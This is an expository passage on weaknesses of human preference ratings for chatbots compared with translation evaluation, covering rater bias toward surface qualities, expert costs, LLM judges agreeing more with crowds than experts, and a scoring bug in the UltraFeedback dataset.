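A careful rater can check a translation against its source, but a chatbot's answer often has no source text to check against, and checking one claim may take longer than reading the whole answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall scores with separate marks for ten kinds of error and found that the overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency.

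Translation also has professionals who can serve as raters. For general requests, the kind of expert needed changes from one question to the next, and experts may be expensive. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at about $48,500, or $16 for each of roughly 3,000 judgements. Language models may not be a good substitute for experts, since the three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority.

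Finally, WMT has collected and published ratings every year since 2006, which let researchers discover that crowd workers prefer literal translations and change the protocol. Most preference datasets were collected only once, and many can't support such checks. Jha had to exclude two of the four he considered, one because only one person had rated each conversation and the other because it contained only combined scores. Faults can also go unnoticed for months after release, as did a scoring bug that Wu describes in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Someone found it by reading examples, and correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of them.
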